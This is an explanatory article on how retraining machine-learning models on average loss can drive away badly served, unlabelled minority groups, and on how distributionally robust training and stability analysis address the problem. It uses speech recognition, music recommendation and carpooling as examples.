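# Protecting unlabelled minority groups with distributionally robust training, and how retraining on average loss can drive them away

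## Average loss, hidden groups and repeated retraining

Distributionally robust training fits a machine-learning model so that it works tolerably for every sizeable part of its user population, not only on average. It matters most where developers cannot tell which users belong to which group, because they can then neither measure how well the model works for a group nor train it to protect that group specifically. Regular retraining on the system's own users can leave a badly served group worse off, because its members may stop using the system and the developer then trains the next version on data from those who stayed.

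Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018) first set out the problem in this form in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*. They opened with the example of a speech recogniser, a program that turns recorded speech into text, with millions of users and systematically high errors on minority accents. They worked out conditions under which repeated retraining goes wrong, proposed a robust alternative, and tested it on simulated data and a text autocomplete task. The speech recogniser is still the easiest example to reason about, partly because its users can usually leave.

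### Loss, risk and what an average leaves out

A *loss* is a number that measures how badly a model did on one example. For a recogniser, it might be the fraction of words it got wrong in a sentence. The *risk* of a model is its expected loss, the average over everyone who might use it. Developers don't have data on all of these people, so they usually choose the model with the lowest average loss on their training examples. This is called empirical risk minimisation (ERM) or, more plainly, average-loss training.

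Now divide the users into groups. A *group risk* is the expected loss of one group's members under a given model, and the *worst-group risk* is the largest group risk over all groups. If there are K groups, and group k makes up a share αₖ of the users and has group risk Rₖ, the overall risk is

R = α₁R₁ + α₂R₂ + … + α_K R_K,

while the worst-group risk is simply the largest of R₁, …, R_K. A group's size counts in the first quantity and not in the second.

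A recogniser that gives 80% of its users a loss of 0.1 and the other 20% a loss of 0.9 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26. Nobody could infer the 0.9 from that average alone. A second model with a loss of 0.3 for everybody would cut the minority's loss by two thirds, but a developer who chose by average loss would reject it because 0.30 is more than 0.26. The second model would have the lower average loss only if the minority made up more than a quarter of all users.

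Hashimoto and colleagues use the term *representation disparity* for this pattern of low average loss and high loss for a group that makes up a small share of the data. They cite reports of it in speech, face recognition, part-of-speech tagging and automatic video captioning.

In speech recognition, the disparity has persisted through several generations of better systems. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets of accented English. It measured word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. In each dataset, it compared a standard accent, either mainstream US or southern British, with the accent that the recognisers handled worst. The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English against southern British, to 26 points,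 for Vietnamese-accented readers of *The Little Prince* against mainstream US speakers. Choosing the worst accent in each dataset makes the gaps larger, but it does not explain why they persist. The gap narrowed by a statistically significant amount over the period in only two of the eight datasets, and in one of those it was wider again among the newest releases.

The same researchers explain why a developer might not notice. VoxPopuli, a multilingual speech corpus, has about 1,800 transcribed hours, of which 29 (1.6%) are accented English. If a recogniser's error rate rose by 20 percentage points on those 29 hours and stayed the same on the rest, its error rate over the whole corpus would rise by about a third of a point. Developers routinely accept changes of that size to gain another improvement.

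### Why the groups carry no labels

One remedy is to compute each group's risk separately and track the largest, but this requires a group label for every user or example in the test data, and these labels are often missing. An *unlabelled group* is one whose members are not marked in the data, and it may not have been named in advance.

Sometimes nobody collected the labels. Metzger and colleagues shortlisted 39 candidate test datasets because they contained multiple accents, but had to discard several because the recordings had no accent labels. A commercial product's usage logs, which nobody assembled with accents in mind, are unlikely to be better labelled.

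In other cases the law restricts collection, as in US lending. Guidance from the FDIC, the federal agency that insures bank deposits, explains that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars creditors from asking about an applicant's race, color, religion, national origin or sex unless an exception applies, such as a self-test of the lender's own practices. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), an account of how lenders check their models for discrimination, reports that, as a result, lenders generally lack demographic data outside mortgages, even where they could collect it, and test with estimates instead.

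European data-protection law also restricts the collection of data on ethnic origin, religion and similar attributes. The European Union's AI Act previously allowed only providers of "high-risk" systems (in fields such as employment and education) to process such data in order to find and correct bias. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amends the Act to extend this permission, exceptionally and where strictly necessary, to providers of other AI systems and to the organisations that deploy them. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), they must first establish that synthetic or anonymised data would not be sufficient, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. The new article therefore gives European developers a narrow lawful route to some group labels, but does not oblige anyone to look for bias.

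Asking users to volunteer the information has limited value. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), a survey, cites a figure of 14% for the share of Meta's teenage users who provide complete profiles. Those who answer may also differ from those who do not. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (2026) gives the example of sexual orientation, which people have good reasons not to disclose, so optional disclosure produces a skewed sample.

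Groups are hardest to protect when nobody knows in advance which ones will matter. Earlier studies found that English speech recognisers worked less well for children, the elderly, Black speakers in the US, people from lower socioeconomic backgrounds and speakers of stigmatised varieties of English. A developer who had labelled every recording only by accent would have missed the differences by age. The groups that matter may also be defined by circumstances, such as using a cheap microphone or dictating in a moving car. Developers cannot label a category they have not thought of, even if the law allows it and users are willing to help.

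Estimated labels can partly make up for missing ones. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a system, already in use at scale, that estimates the probability of each member's race or ethnicity and compares an AI system's performance across groups without exposing those estimates. This works for categories that someone has named and can predict from other data. Wang and colleagues warn that when the stand-in correlates weakly with the real attribute, the measured bias may be too high or too low.

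### How retraining can make the disparity grow

Hashimoto and colleagues observed that many systems learn from their own users, so a disparity in one model can affect the next. A developer deploys a recogniser, and users decide whether to keep using it based on the errors they encounter. The developer then retrains it on recordings from those who stayed, plus any newcomers. If speakers with a minority accent encounter more errors, more of them leave, so they make up a smaller share of the new training data. A developer who minimises average loss then has less reason to serve them well. The next version may work worse for them, and more of them may leave.

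*Disparity amplification* is the growth of the disparity over such rounds. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) classifies the cycle as a "sampling feedback loop" because the system's performance changes who ends up in the sample. The *retention function* gives the fraction of a group's users who stay for the next round, which decreases as the group's risk rises.

Average loss can improve even as badly served users leave. In the earlier example, suppose that departures shrink the badly served group from 20% of users to 5%, and that every remaining user has the same loss as before. The average falls from 0.26 to 0.14, so a team that tracked only the average would see an improvement.

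A group need not start out small for this to happen. In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, two groups start with equal size and nearly equal accuracy, but chance fluctuations upset the balance and retraining amplifies the imbalance. A disparity does not always start the cycle, which requires users who can leave and do so in response to errors, a developer who retrains on those who remain, and a model that cannot improve for one group without getting worse for another. For example, an employee whose company imposes a dictation tool may face high error rates for years without dropping out of the data.

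The evidence from speech recognition supports parts of this account better than the whole. The recognisers that Metzger and colleagues compared came from different organisations with different training data, so the persistent accent gap is evidence of representation disparity but provides little evidence about amplification. *This Wasn't Made for Me* (Liang and Wassink, 2026) surveyed 215 speakers of under-represented US dialects about what they do when a recogniser fails. The most common answer, at 82.8%, was repeating themselves, and 49.8% said they stop using the technology. All respondents also reported using voice technology regularly, so the second figure can hardly mean that half had left for good.

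In their survey, 58.1% of Atlanta respondents said they change how they speak when the system fails, an adaptation that the simple cycle leaves out. If these people keep using the system, the developer receives recordings of their adjusted speech, and a model retrained on those recordings may learn little about how they normally talk.

### How this aim differs from equal error rates

Much of the research on fairness in machine learning relies on predefined groups. Demographic parity requires equal rates of favourable decisions across those groups. Equality of opportunity requires that qualified people have the same chance of a favourable decision whichever group they belong to, and equalized odds also requires that unqualified people have the same chance of a mistaken approval. Wang and colleagues point out that applying any of these criteria directly requires complete demographic information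 in both training and evaluation. The criteria also suit yes-or-no decisions such as hiring better than tasks such as transcription, where no outcome counts as favourable.

Lowering the worst-group risk is a different goal from equalizing error rates, even when group labels exist. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.3 for both of two groups, and another has losses of 0.1 and 0.28. A rule that demanded equal error rates would select the first, although both groups do better under the second. A model with a loss of 0.9 for everyone would also pass. If the concern is that people will leave, the worst-group risk is the more natural target because it measures how badly the model serves the group it serves worst. Hashimoto and colleagues also point to simultaneous work by Liu and others, who found that enforcing a fairness constraint at one time does not ensure fairness later.

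Training without group labels is different from "fairness through unawareness", the policy of keeping attributes such as race or sex out of the model's inputs, though the two are easy to confuse. That policy offers no protection here, because the recogniser could have losses of 0.1 and 0.9 even if it never received information about anyone's background.

Something has to stand in for the missing labels, however. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate* argues that most fairness problems are intractable with neither demographic information nor assumptions, and this seems right. Hashimoto and colleagues assume a minimum group size. The developer chooses the smallest group to protect, and the method guards against high loss for any group at least that large. Because the method is so general, the people it protects may not match any group known to have suffered discrimination. Hashimoto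 and colleagues therefore call it unsuitable for decisions about loans, criminality or admissions, even though the lending rules above are one reason labels go missing.

### The decisions a practitioner faces

Someone responsible for a system of this kind first has to work out whether repeated retraining would drive a group away or leave its share of users roughly the same. The answer depends heavily on the retention function, so they then need to check whether badly served users really do leave.

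If retraining on average loss is likely to drive a minority group away, or the disparity between groups is unacceptable even if nobody leaves, the developer needs a different training objective. The main candidate is distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), which minimises the highest expected loss over all distributions within a set distance of the training distribution. The developer must choose that distance and consider whether protecting groups in one round of training is enough to keep them all over many rounds. A simpler option is to train one model, see which examples it gets wrong, and give those more weight when training a second. With either method, the examples with the highest loss may be noise rather than data from neglected people, and a large neural network may fit every training example so closely that reweighting changes little. Teams that train language models on preferences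 pooled from many users must also decide whose preferences should count when those users disagree.

Someone then has to choose among the trained models and monitor the chosen one after release, still without knowing who belongs to which group. The last step is to decide how much average performance to give up for the protection, and whether the developer would do more good by spending the same money on collecting labels or recording more speakers.

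## Working out whether retraining will drive a group away

A group that loses users to errors may still settle at a size where new users replace those who leave. It dwindles when each round of departures makes the next model so much worse for the group that even more users leave. Hashimoto and colleagues expressed this as a rule for the number of users in each round, and derived a test for whether an imbalance between groups grows or fades.

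### The rule for next round's users

Let λₖ be the expected number of users in group k this round, Rₖ their group risk under the current model, ν the retention function, and bₖ the number of new users who join the group each round. The group's expected number of users next round is

λₖ × ν(Rₖ) + bₖ.

A group of 2,000 that keeps 70% of its members and gains 300 will have 1,700 in the next round. If its risk stayed the same, it would keep shrinking toward 1,000, where 300 members leave and 300 join each round.

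A group's risk changes when the developer retrains on the new mix of users. If the group's share of users has fallen, its risk usually rises and its retention falls.

A *fixed point* is a set of user numbers that stays the same from one round to the next, even with retraining. At a fixed point, every group satisfies λₖ = bₖ / (1 − ν(Rₖ)). The fixed point is *stable* if numbers that start close to it return to it, and *unstable* if they move away. User numbers and training samples always fluctuate, so an unstable fixed point is little use in practice, even if all groups have the same size and risk there.

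The rule simplifies user behaviour considerably by assuming that users decide independently, that they respond to their group's expected loss, and that all groups share one retention function. The stability analysis also ignores sampling error. The exact form of the rule matters less, since Hashimoto and colleagues obtain nearly the same test when a group's number of users next round is any smooth function of its current number and its risk.

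### What decides whether an imbalance grows

Suppose a group gains a few users by chance. Its share rises slightly, so retraining moves the model slightly in its favour. Its risk falls, and the risk of other groups may rise. More of its members therefore stay, and some of the extra users would have stayed anyway. The fixed point is unstable if the group's lead is larger at the end of the round than at the start.

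Proposition 1 of Hashimoto and colleagues combines these steps in one matrix, evaluated at the fixed point:

J = diag(ν) − diag(λν′) · G H⁻¹ Gᵀ · S.

It is easiest to read from right to left:

- S converts a change in user numbers into a change in shares.
- H is the Hessian, which measures how sharply the average loss curves around its minimum. G has one row per group, containing the gradient of that group's risk, or how fast the risk changes as the model's parameters change. The product H⁻¹Gᵀ gives the distance that the model moves when the shares change (with the sign reversed), and the remaining G converts that movement into changes in each group's risk.
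- ν′ is the slope of the retention function. Multiplying it by λ gives the number of users who stay or leave because of the change in risk.
- diag(ν) accounts for the users who carry over from one round to the next regardless.

Each eigenvalue of J is the factor by which one round multiplies a particular pattern of imbalance. If any eigenvalue has an absolute value greater than 1, the fixed point is unstable.

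The test becomes simpler for k groups of equal size with the same risk R. Their Corollary 1 shows that this even-handed fixed point is unstable if

largest eigenvalue of G H⁻¹ Gᵀ > k × (1 − ν(R)) / (−ν′(R)).

The left side measures how much the groups' interests conflict, meaning that moving the model towards one group moves it away from another. On the right, 1 − ν(R) is the fraction of users who leave each round, and −ν′(R) is how steeply retention falls as risk rises. Instability is less likely when many users leave each round and more likely when retention falls steeply with risk.

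### A worked example: estimating a mean

In an example from Hashimoto and colleagues, the developer chooses one number θ for all users. Everyone in one group has the value −1, and everyone in the other has +1. A user's loss is the squared distance between θ and their value, and retention is exp(−R). Suppose 1,000 new users join each group every round.

Average-loss training returns the mean of the users' values. When the groups are the same size, the mean is 0 and both groups have a risk of 1. Each group then keeps e⁻¹, or about 37%, of its members, and its size at the fixed point is 1,000 / (1 − 0.368), or about 1,582.

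At θ = 0 the gradients of the two group risks are 2 and −2, and the average loss has a curvature of 2. The matrix G H⁻¹ Gᵀ therefore has 2 on the diagonal and −2 elsewhere, and its eigenvalues are 0 and 4. (Hashimoto and colleagues give the Hessian as 1/2, which is its inverse, but their figure of 4 is correct.) The right side of the condition is 2(1 − e⁻¹)/e⁻¹ = 2(e − 1), or about 3.44. Since 4 is more than 3.44, the fair answer is unstable.

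The growth rate also follows from the rule. If the group at +1 has a small surplus of δ users and the group at −1 has an equal shortfall, the mean moves from 0 to m = δ/1,582. The risk of the group at +1 falls from 1 to (1 − m)², which is roughly 1 − 2m, so its retention rises from e⁻¹ to roughly e⁻¹(1 + 2m). Of the surplus users, δ/e stay, and the higher retention keeps another 1,582 × 2m/e = 2δ/e users. The new surplus is 3δ/e, or about 1.10δ, and the other group's shortfall grows by the same factor. The gap therefore grows by about 10% a round and doubles about every seven rounds.

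Starting from 1,650 and 1,500 users, the full calculation gives these figures:

| Round | Users at +1 | Users at −1 | Share at −1 | Risk of group at −1 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,650 | 1,500 | 48% | 1.10 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1,717 | 1,471 | 46% | 1.16 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 1,817 | 1,412 | 44% | 1.27 | 0.98 |
| 20 | 2,370 | 1,240 | 34% | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 4,430 | 1,092 | 20% | 2.57 | 0.63 |

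Little seems to happen for ten rounds, and the average loss falls throughout. The smaller group never empties, because 1,000 new members arrive each round. It levels off near 1,019 members, and by then about 98% of them leave after a single round. The larger group keeps almost everyone and grows by nearly 1,000 a round, so the smaller group's share tends to zero. A team that counted only sign-ups would see no difference between the groups.

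A starting gap of 150 users is not necessary either. With about 3,160 users in the training sample, chance alone typically moves the sample mean by about 0.018, as much as a real gap of 56 users would.

A developer could stabilise this example by adding a penalty of 0.2 × θ², which pulls θ towards 0. This raises the curvature from 2 to 2.4 and lowers the left side of the condition from 4 to 3.33, just under the threshold. The penalty helps here only because 0 happens to be the fair value of θ. Hashimoto and colleagues warn that extra curvature can just as well stabilise an unfair fixed point.

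### Why estimating a median is worse

If we replace the squared loss with the absolute distance between θ and the user's value, average-loss training returns a median. When the groups are exactly equal in size, every number from −1 to +1 minimises the average loss, including the fair answer 0. If one group is larger by even a single user, the median is that group's value, so its risk drops to 0 while the smaller group's rises to 2.

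No retention function that decreases with risk can stabilise the balanced point. Even if retention falls only slightly as risk rises, the larger group keeps a larger fraction of its members than the smaller one, so the gap widens. In terms of the earlier condition, the average loss has no curvature at the balanced point to limit how far the model moves.

With the same retention function and arrivals as before, groups of 1,576 and 1,574 users become 2,576 and 1,213 after one round. After three rounds, the smaller group's share is 20%. With squared loss, it took thirty rounds to reach that share, even though the groups started 150 users apart instead of two.

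Most real models fall somewhere between these examples. Whether retraining drives a group away depends on how abruptly the best model changes when the mix of users changes, and a developer cannot tell that from the current error rates.

### Why a fairness constraint may leave the loop running

A developer with group labels might try to stop the cycle by imposing a standard fairness criterion at every retraining. Zhang, Tekin and colleagues (2019) studied this for two groups in *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making*, using the same rule for next round's users. In their main setting, the developer approves everyone whose score exceeds a threshold, which may differ between groups, and minimises the average error subject to the chosen criterion.

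Their analysis depends on a *monotonicity condition*: when one group makes up a larger share of users, the resulting decisions retain more of that group and fewer of the other. They prove that this condition holds if the developer minimises the average of the two groups' losses weighted by their shares, those losses change whenever the shares change, and users leave in response to the same losses.

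Suppose, for contradiction, that group A's share rises and the new best decision is worse for A. It must then be better for B, or the developer would have kept the old decision. But the developer already rejected that trade, a gain for B at A's expense, when B had more weight, so it cannot be worth making now that B has less.

Theorem 1 applies to a service whose initial mix of users matches the mix of new arrivals and whose groups are both growing, as they would be shortly after launch. If the first model retains group B better than group A, then A's share falls in every later round, A's retention keeps falling, and B's keeps rising.

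It may still stop short of zero. When the groups' characteristics stay fixed, Zhang and colleagues show that the ratio of A to B approaches

(arrivals of A / arrivals of B) × (1 − B's final retention) / (1 − A's final retention).

If arrivals are equal and final retention is 60% for A and 90% for B, the ratio of A's users to B's is 0.1/0.4, so A ends up with 20% of the users. If final retention were 60% and 65%, A would end up with about 47%. The theorem gives the direction in which A's share moves, but a developer needs the final retention rates to work out how far.

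The monotonicity condition still holds under three constraints, which are using the same threshold for both groups, statistical parity (also called demographic parity), and equal opportunity. Zhang and colleagues apply equal opportunity to unqualified rather than qualified people, but the analysis is essentially the same. Under each constraint, choosing one group's threshold determines the other's, so the developer generally cannot give both groups their own best thresholds. The developer can still raise or lower both thresholds together, and minimising the average error moves them towards the pair that suits the larger group. They move further as that group grows.

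Equal loss does hold the groups' shares steady in this model. Users leave because of loss, so if both groups have the same loss, the same fraction of each leaves and the mix of users converges to the mix of arrivals. By the same reasoning, statistical parity would work for a service whose users stay when it approves them and leave when it rejects them. The criterion has to equalise whatever makes users leave, and in most services nobody knows exactly what that is.

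Zhang and colleagues ran simulations with artificial data in which every criterion except equal loss produced a heavily skewed population. One group came to dominate even in some cases when the other had more arrivals. They also trained classifiers on the Adult dataset, a set of personal records used to predict whether someone earns at least $50,000 a year, with groups divided by sex, race or nationality. The records don't include who stays with a service, so they simulated departures using the assumed rule. The experiments show what the model implies for realistic data, but they are not evidence that real users behave this way.

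The same researchers also considered decisions that gradually change the groups themselves. In one case, the badly treated part of a group leaves faster, which changes the group's composition. In the other, members work to lower their own losses, much as speakers change how they talk when a recogniser fails. In both cases, if the groups change slowly compared with how fast the shares and thresholds move, the disparity can grow faster than it would with fixed groups.

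### Newcomers who resemble the current users

In the rule so far, the number of new users from each group never changes. This slows the decline of a badly served group, since it keeps gaining new members. Services that grow by word of mouth may not have this steady supply of new users.

De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, simulated a platform with 1,000 users, 495 in Group 1 and 505 in Group 2. Users who receive a content recommendation stay, and the others leave. Group 2 is slightly more interested in the content, so its members have a 50% chance of receiving a recommendation, compared with 40% for Group 1. A new user immediately replaces each one who leaves, and the chance that the new user belongs to a group equals that group's current share of users. The population ends up consisting mostly of Group 2.

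Suppose every user receives a decision in every round. If Group 1's share is p, its expected share next round is p − 0.1 × p(1 − p). Starting from 49.5%, the share falls to about 26% after ten rounds and 11% after twenty, and it continues towards zero. If the same fixed number of new users had joined each group every round, these retention rates would have left Group 1 with about 45% of the users.

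This simulation never retrains the model, and the chances of a recommendation stay at 40% and 50%. The group shrinks only because its members leave at a higher rate and newcomers join in the same proportions as the existing population. A developer could therefore freeze the model and still lose the group, although retraining on the skewed data would presumably make things worse.

*Addressing Polarization and Unfairness in Performative Prediction* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an even simpler example with retraining and no separate arrivals. One group has 70% of the users and the value 1, the other has 30% and the value 0, and the developer again minimises squared loss. Each round, the larger group's share rises by 0.1 times the difference between the groups' losses. If each model is trained on the current users, the distance from an equal split grows by a factor of 1.2 every round.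 The smaller group's share falls from 30% to 26%, 21%, 15%, 9% and 0.2%, and then to zero.

### When the loop does not run

*One model can serve both groups.* If the same parameters minimise every group's risk, all the gradients in G are zero and a change in shares does not change the model. The matrix J then contains only retention rates, which are below 1, so imbalances fade. One group may still have a higher risk, for example because its recordings are noisier. Its share will then settle below its share of arrivals, but retraining will not widen the gap further.

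A conflict between groups may also be a sign that training stopped too early. *When majority rules, minority loses* (2025) trained image-recognition networks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with one subgroup under-represented to varying degrees. The minority's accuracy lagged at first and then caught up, on both the training and the test data. In the most imbalanced setting, the ResNet-50 network needed 157% extra training for the minority to reach the chosen threshold, and the VGG19 network needed 280%. A developer who stops when the average levels off could therefore deploy a model that favours one group over the other when longer training would have served both. These experiments used artificial imbalances in photographs, so they show that this can happen, but not how often it happens with accents or dialects.

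At a fixed point, the fraction of users who are new equals the fraction who leave. If that fraction is large, most users in each round are new, and past imbalances have little effect. Suppose users in the mean-estimation example were less tolerant of errors, with retention of exp(−2R) instead of exp(−R). At the balanced point, only 14% would stay each round. The right side of the condition would rise from 3.44 to 6.39, and each round would shrink a small imbalance to 68% of its size. The less tolerant population is the stable one, but only because almost everybody leaves. This protection also depends on newcomers arriving in steady numbers from each group.

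*Retention barely depends on error.* If people stay or leave for other reasons, a worse model drives few of them away. How weak the dependence has to be varies with how many people leave for those other reasons. In the mean-estimation example with a retention function of 0.9 − 0.02R, 12% of users leave each round at the balanced point, most of them for reasons unrelated to error, and each round multiplies an imbalance by 0.92. If the function is 1 − 0.02R instead, errors are the only reason anyone leaves. Users are just as sensitive to error, but the factor is 1.02, so the imbalance grows, doubling about every 35 rounds. Halving the sensitivity to 0.01 would slow the growth without stopping it. So a team that finds only a weak link between errors and departures cannot conclude that it is safe without also knowing the overall departure rate.

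Jin and colleagues cite a general guarantee that combines some of these considerations. It applies to any setting in which the deployed model changes the data that the developer collects next. Repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε(1 + β/γ) < 1,

where ε limits how strongly the next population responds to the model and to the existing population, β limits how fast the gradient of the loss can change, and γ is the minimum curvature of the loss. For the squared loss in the examples above, β and γ are both 2, so ε must be below one half. The 70/30 example fails this test because, for any given model, an existing imbalance carries over in full.

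The guarantee applies only to strongly convex losses, which curve upward by at least a minimum amount everywhere, so it does not cover deep neural networks. A group may also survive even if the test fails, and the groups may not be equally well served at a stable point that passes it.

### When users can switch to another service

The analysis so far assumes that users who leave do not join another service. Dean, Curmei and colleagues (2022) analysed several services at once in *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining*. In their setup, each group shifts towards the services that make fewer errors for it, and each service keeps adjusting its model to reduce the average loss of its own users. The services cannot see who belongs to which group.

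Under these assumptions, and if risks are convex functions of the model's parameters, the stable outcomes are almost always *segmented*, meaning that each group uses only one service. A group can stay divided between services only if each of them is already the best possible for that group, which is unlikely, and a small change would undo it. One simulation used 2018 Californian census data, with three services predicting commuting times for six racial groups that each made up between 1.2% and 61% of the population. There too, each group ended up using only one service.

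Users can be better off choosing among several services than relying on a single one that neglects them. Dean and colleagues find that the total loss over all groups never rises as groups switch services and the services retrain, and that small groups can do better than they would with only one provider. They also show that the worst-off group's risk can remain arbitrarily high, and in another simulation, with 50 groups, adding more services made some groups worse off. An individual developer still has the same problem, because a group that leaves for a better service disappears from that developer's training data.

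### Estimating the effect for a small group

Few developers could calculate the full matrix J, but for a group that is a small part of the user base, the rule reduces to something they can estimate with one retraining experiment. They can remove 10% of the group's training examples, retrain, and measure how much the group's risk rises. They can then work out whether the shortfall next round would be more or less than 10%.

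Suppose that a speech recogniser keeps 90% of a group's members each month, that the group's size is steady, and that each additional percentage point of word error lowers the group's retention by half a point. If the group lost 10% of its members, nine tenths of that loss would carry over, leaving a shortfall of 9% the next month. If the retrained model's error rate on the group rose by half a point, a further 0.25% would leave. The shortfall would then be 9.25%, which is smaller than the original 10%, so the group would recover. If the error rate rose by three points, a further 1.5% would leave, bringing the shortfall to 10.5%, and it would keep growing with further retraining.

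This calculation assumes steady arrivals. If newcomers instead reflect the current mix of users, the group also gains 10% fewer new members, which adds another 1% to the shortfall. The shortfall is then at least 10% before counting anyone who leaves because the model got worse, and it grows if higher error makes users any less likely to stay.

The experiment needs examples that the developer knows come from the group, so the developer can test an accent that someone has thought to record but not a group that nobody has named. The developer can measure the rise in error directly by retraining. The half-point drop in retention is harder to establish, since the developer must know how many people left because of the errors.

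## Checking whether badly served users really leave

Both the stability test and the retraining experiment need the slope of the retention function. Most published evidence comes from comparing the departure rates of different groups or asking people what they do when a system fails. Neither method measures the slope, and the results don't all agree.

### Niche listeners on a music service

Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) provide the closest match to the loop in real usage data, in *Stay or Stray*. They analysed about 410 million user-item interactions on a commercial music platform and classed items as popular or niche by overall popularity. They called users popular-heavy if at least 70% of their interactions were with popular items, niche-heavy if at least 70% were with niche items, and mixed otherwise. They counted a user as having left, or "churned", after 30 consecutive days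 without activity.

Close to half of the niche-heavy users churned, against about a quarter of the popular-heavy users. A gap that large would affect the makeup of the user base even if the developer never retrained the model. If half of the niche-heavy users and a quarter of the popular-heavy users left in every round, and equal numbers of new users joined each group, the niche-heavy group would settle at a third of all users.

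The comparison does not establish that poor recommendations drove the niche listeners away. They may have found too few of their favourite artists in the catalogue, or subscribed to several services at once. They may also listen less often, which makes a silent month more likely even for someone who never quits. A more direct clue in the logs is that users who churned tended to click on items further down the recommendation list, which may mean the system ranked what they wanted too low. But a recommender that favours popular music will rank niche items low for everyone, so click position may just be another measure of the same difference in taste. Comparing well-served niche listeners with badly served ones would be more informative.

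The researchers also grouped users by what they played, not by demographics, so these figures don't show whether older listeners or speakers of a minority language, for example, leave at a higher rate. What users play can change, and the recommender influences it.

### How a niche group can grow and then disappear

Shashidhar and colleagues also built a model of the process, in which users respond to errors by coming back less often. A fraction p of the population belongs to the popular class and the rest to the niche class. Each class has an arrival rate between 0 and 1, which is α₁ for the popular class and α₋₁ for the niche class. The recommender guesses the class of each arriving user from a list of features. A correct guess means suitable recommendations and raises that class's arrival rate, while a wrong guess lowers it. The popular class's rate changes at an average speed of

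p × α₁ × (2q₁ − 1),

where q₁ is the fraction of its members whom the recommender classifies correctly. The niche class follows the same rule, with 1 − p in place of p. A class therefore grows more active if the recommender is right about more than half of its members, and less active otherwise. The model also assumes that the recommender adapts much faster than users do, so it always has the best fit to the current arrivals.

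Under these assumptions the two classes cannot both disappear. Whether the niche class survives depends on how much the classes' features overlap. Let μ₁ and μ₋₁ be the average features of the two classes. If these point in opposite directions, one model can serve both classes, and both arrival rates climb to 1 whatever the mix of users. If they point in similar directions, data from the popular class pulls the recommender towards misclassifying niche users. The niche class starts to disengage once p exceeds the threshold

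p* = α₋₁‖μ₋₁‖² / (α₁⟨μ₁, μ₋₁⟩ + α₋₁‖μ₋₁‖²).

Here ⟨μ₁, μ₋₁⟩ measures the overlap, and ‖μ₋₁‖² measures how strongly the niche users' own data pulls the recommender towards them. Both use features rescaled to account for their spread. The more the classes overlap, the smaller the popular class's share of the population needs to be for the niche class to disengage. This threshold can be below one half. In one simulation, the niche class disengaged when it made up half of the population, but both classes stayed when the popular class made up only a quarter.

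The threshold moves as the arrival rates change, so a system can head towards keeping both classes and then reverse. In the researchers' example, the classes are equal in size and both arrival rates start at 0.5. The threshold is 0.532, which is above p = 0.5, so both rates rise at first, but the popular class's rate rises faster. By the time the popular class's rate reaches 0.601 and the niche class's reaches 0.506, the popular class supplies 54% of arrivals and the threshold has dropped to 0.49. The niche class's rate then starts to fall, and eventually only the popular class remains. Anyone who tracked only the niche class's arrival rate would have seen it grow slowly until it began to fall, even though the class's share of arrivals was already shrinking.

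To connect the model to the platform, Shashidhar and colleagues estimated user features from the logs, fitted the model to them and simulated 100,000 steps. The niche class disengaged, which they regard as concrete evidence that the model captures bias in real recommenders. That claim seems too strong. The result shows that real users' features overlap enough, given the real mix of users, to cross the threshold. It cannot show that errors make people come back less often, because that effect is built into the simulation.

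### Carpool drivers who earned less and stayed

A group can also do worse on a platform without leaving it any faster. On BlaBlaCar, a carpooling service popular in France, passengers choose among long-distance drivers after seeing their names, photos and reviews. Lambin and Palikot (2026), in *Fighting discrimination with reputation*, used names and facial-recognition software to identify drivers of Arabic or African origin. Minority drivers with five or fewer reviews earned 11.6% less revenue than similar non-minority drivers.

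In December 2018, the researchers revisited the driver profiles they had recorded earlier and counted a driver as having left if no new reviews had appeared since. Among established drivers, the odds of leaving were about 12% lower for minority drivers than for others, after adjusting for characteristics such as age and how often they posted trips. New drivers of all backgrounds were much more likely to leave than established ones, but the researchers found no evidence that new minority drivers left more often than other newcomers. A driver who stays but sells no seats would also receive no reviews, so the researchers repeated the analysis using published listings instead and got similar results.

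These drivers, however, faced biased passengers rather than an inaccurate model. Lambin and Palikot estimate that passengers expected a ride with a new minority driver to merit 3.06 out of 5, but those who took the ride gave it 4.92 on average. Good reviews corrected the expectation, and the revenue gap shrank to 3.3% for drivers with more than 15 reviews. New minority drivers therefore had a reason to put up with a bad start, and they cut their prices more than other newcomers did to get through it. Someone whose accent a speech recogniser handles badly can't expect a similar improvement if each new version works worse for them.

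BlaBlaCar drivers would also usually make the journey anyway, so even one paying passenger helps pay for the petrol. The case is good evidence that disadvantaged users don't necessarily leave, but it provides little evidence about how people respond to a model's errors.

### What people do when a voice system fails

Evidence on voice systems is closer to the running example but weaker, since it comes almost entirely from people who still use them. The answers in Liang and Wassink's survey, in which about half of all respondents said they stop using the technology when it fails, varied widely between its four locations:

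| Location | Respondents | Felt that the technology excluded their culture or ethnicity | Found that it took physical effort | Stop using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 86 | 44% | 28% | 48% |
| Gulf Coast | 61 | 52% | 38% | 36% |
| Miami Beach | 43 | 63% | 40% | 56% |
| Tucson | 25 | 72% | 60% | 80% |

Tucson, where most respondents were Native American, had the most complaints and the most people who stop using the service. But Gulf Coast respondents complained more than those in Atlanta and were less likely to stop. The table is at best weak evidence that retention falls as service gets worse, because it covers four convenience samples with no comparison group and no measured error rates.

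The survey listed stopping alongside repeating oneself and asking someone else for help, and respondents could choose several answers. Many who chose stopping probably meant that they give up on a particular attempt. The Atlanta questionnaire did not offer completing the task by hand as an option, but 69% of respondents elsewhere said they do this. These people still have an account and may use the system again the same day, but the developer loses a recording of the kind of speech that the system handles badly.

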